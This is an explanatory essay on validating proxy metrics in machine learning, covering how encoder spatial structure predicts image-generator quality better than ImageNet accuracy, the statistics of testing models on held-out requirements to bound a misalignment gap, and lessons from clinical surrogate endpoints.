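Across 27 encoders, the absolute correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the generated images was only 0.26. For four measures of spatial structure, it was 0.85 to 0.89. The simplest of these is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches of an image minus the average between distant ones. The difference between ImageNet accuracy and the spatial measures held for generators of three sizes.

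If the 27 encoders were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 would be about 0.70 to 0.93, and the interval for 0.26 would include zero. Several encoders belong to the same families, so the true intervals are wider. The difference between the two kinds of score is still far too large to depend on one or two models.

Singh and colleagues also changed the proxy deliberately. In one encoder, DINOv2, they added a multiple of the whole-image summary vector to every patch. As the multiple rose from 0 to 0.5, ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while the generator's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This proxy inversion occurred under a controlled change, so it is much stronger evidence than a correlation. It doesn't show that information about the whole image is harmful in itself, because adding the same vector to every patch also makes the patches more alike.

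Making the opposite change, by subtracting part of the average patch vector and replacing one layer of REPA with a convolution that preserves spatial detail, improved FID from 32.4 to 18.2 for PE-Core-G, the encoder with 82.8% ImageNet accuracy. Under ordinary REPA, PE-Core-G trailed DINOv2 by 13 points of FID after 100,000 training steps but by less than 3 after 400,000. The spatial score may therefore be a better predictor of how fast a generator learns than of how good it eventually becomes.

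### Testing on fresh requirements

A measure kept out of training gives some protection against a bad proxy. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) works out how much protection many such measures can give. It describes what a developer wants as a large population of requirements, which it calls proxies, each with a loss, a distribution of examples and a highest acceptable loss. For example, a requirement might be "answer questions about the colour of small objects with at most 20% errors". The model trains on some of these requirements. The misalignment gap is the average violation over the whole population minus the average violation over the training requirements.

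Their simplest test draws new requirements at random and accepts the model only if it passes them all. Let γ be the margin by which a violation must exceed the limit to matter, ε the share of such violations the developer can tolerate, and δ the acceptable chance of passing a model that has more. The test needs

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples each

For γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the test draws 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. With 35 examples, it detects a serious violation at least half the time. If more than 5% of requirements are seriously violated, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of detecting a violation, so the model's chance of passing all 120 draws is below 0.975¹²⁰, or 4.8%.

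The test often fails good models. Suppose a model makes 10% errors on every requirement, where the limit is 20%. With 35 questions per requirement, it fails any one requirement about 2% of the time, so it passes all 120 only about 9% of the time. With 100 questions per requirement, it would pass all 120 about 90% of the time. Estimating the size of the misalignment gap takes even more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's basic method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 examples for an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence. Their refined method needs fewer examples than the basic one when the permitted error is small, but they prove that the number of requirements must in general grow with 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted error.

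These guarantees hold only if the developer fixes the model before drawing the requirements, and draws them independently from a population that represents what the developer wants. If the model fails the test and the developer adjusts it and tests it again on the same requirements, the guarantees no longer hold.

A representative population is much harder to obtain. A model with well-matched latents and wrong answers would pass a thousand variations on cosine similarity. The theory also doesn't establish how many training requirements a model needs before it generalises to new ones. It gives developers good reason to hold back whole measures as well as individual questions, but they can't use it to decide which measures to include.

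### When a cheap proxy is worth using

Few proxies would meet Prentice's criterion exactly, and *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about surrogates. A weak proxy can still save a lot of work. If score and accuracy are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten candidates is on average 0.77 standard deviations more accurate than the average candidate. Measuring the accuracy of two random candidates and keeping the better one gains only 0.56 on average. But if the correlation is −0.5, the highest-scoring of ten is on average 0.77 standard deviations less accurate, so a developer needs good evidence of the correlation's sign before using the proxy.

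The proxy must also take less work to measure than the target. The spatial score of an image encoder meets this requirement because a developer can compute it before training any generator. The alignment score of a finished vision-language model doesn't, because the model is already trained and checking 191 multiple-choice answers takes little work. PRISM doesn't either, since its probes and replacement tests take about one GPU-hour per model and benchmark and require the correct answers anyway. An alignment score could save more work if it predicted final accuracy from an early checkpoint, but nobody has validated it for that.

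Developers who use a proxy can still measure the target in some cases. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers whose clinical trials rely on a surrogate to consider collecting the target outcome as well, since it can reveal harms and help validate the surrogate later. A developer who screens candidate models by a proxy score could likewise measure the accuracy of the few that pass and of a few random rejects. Without the rejects, it would be hard to notice if the proxy had started to discard the best models.
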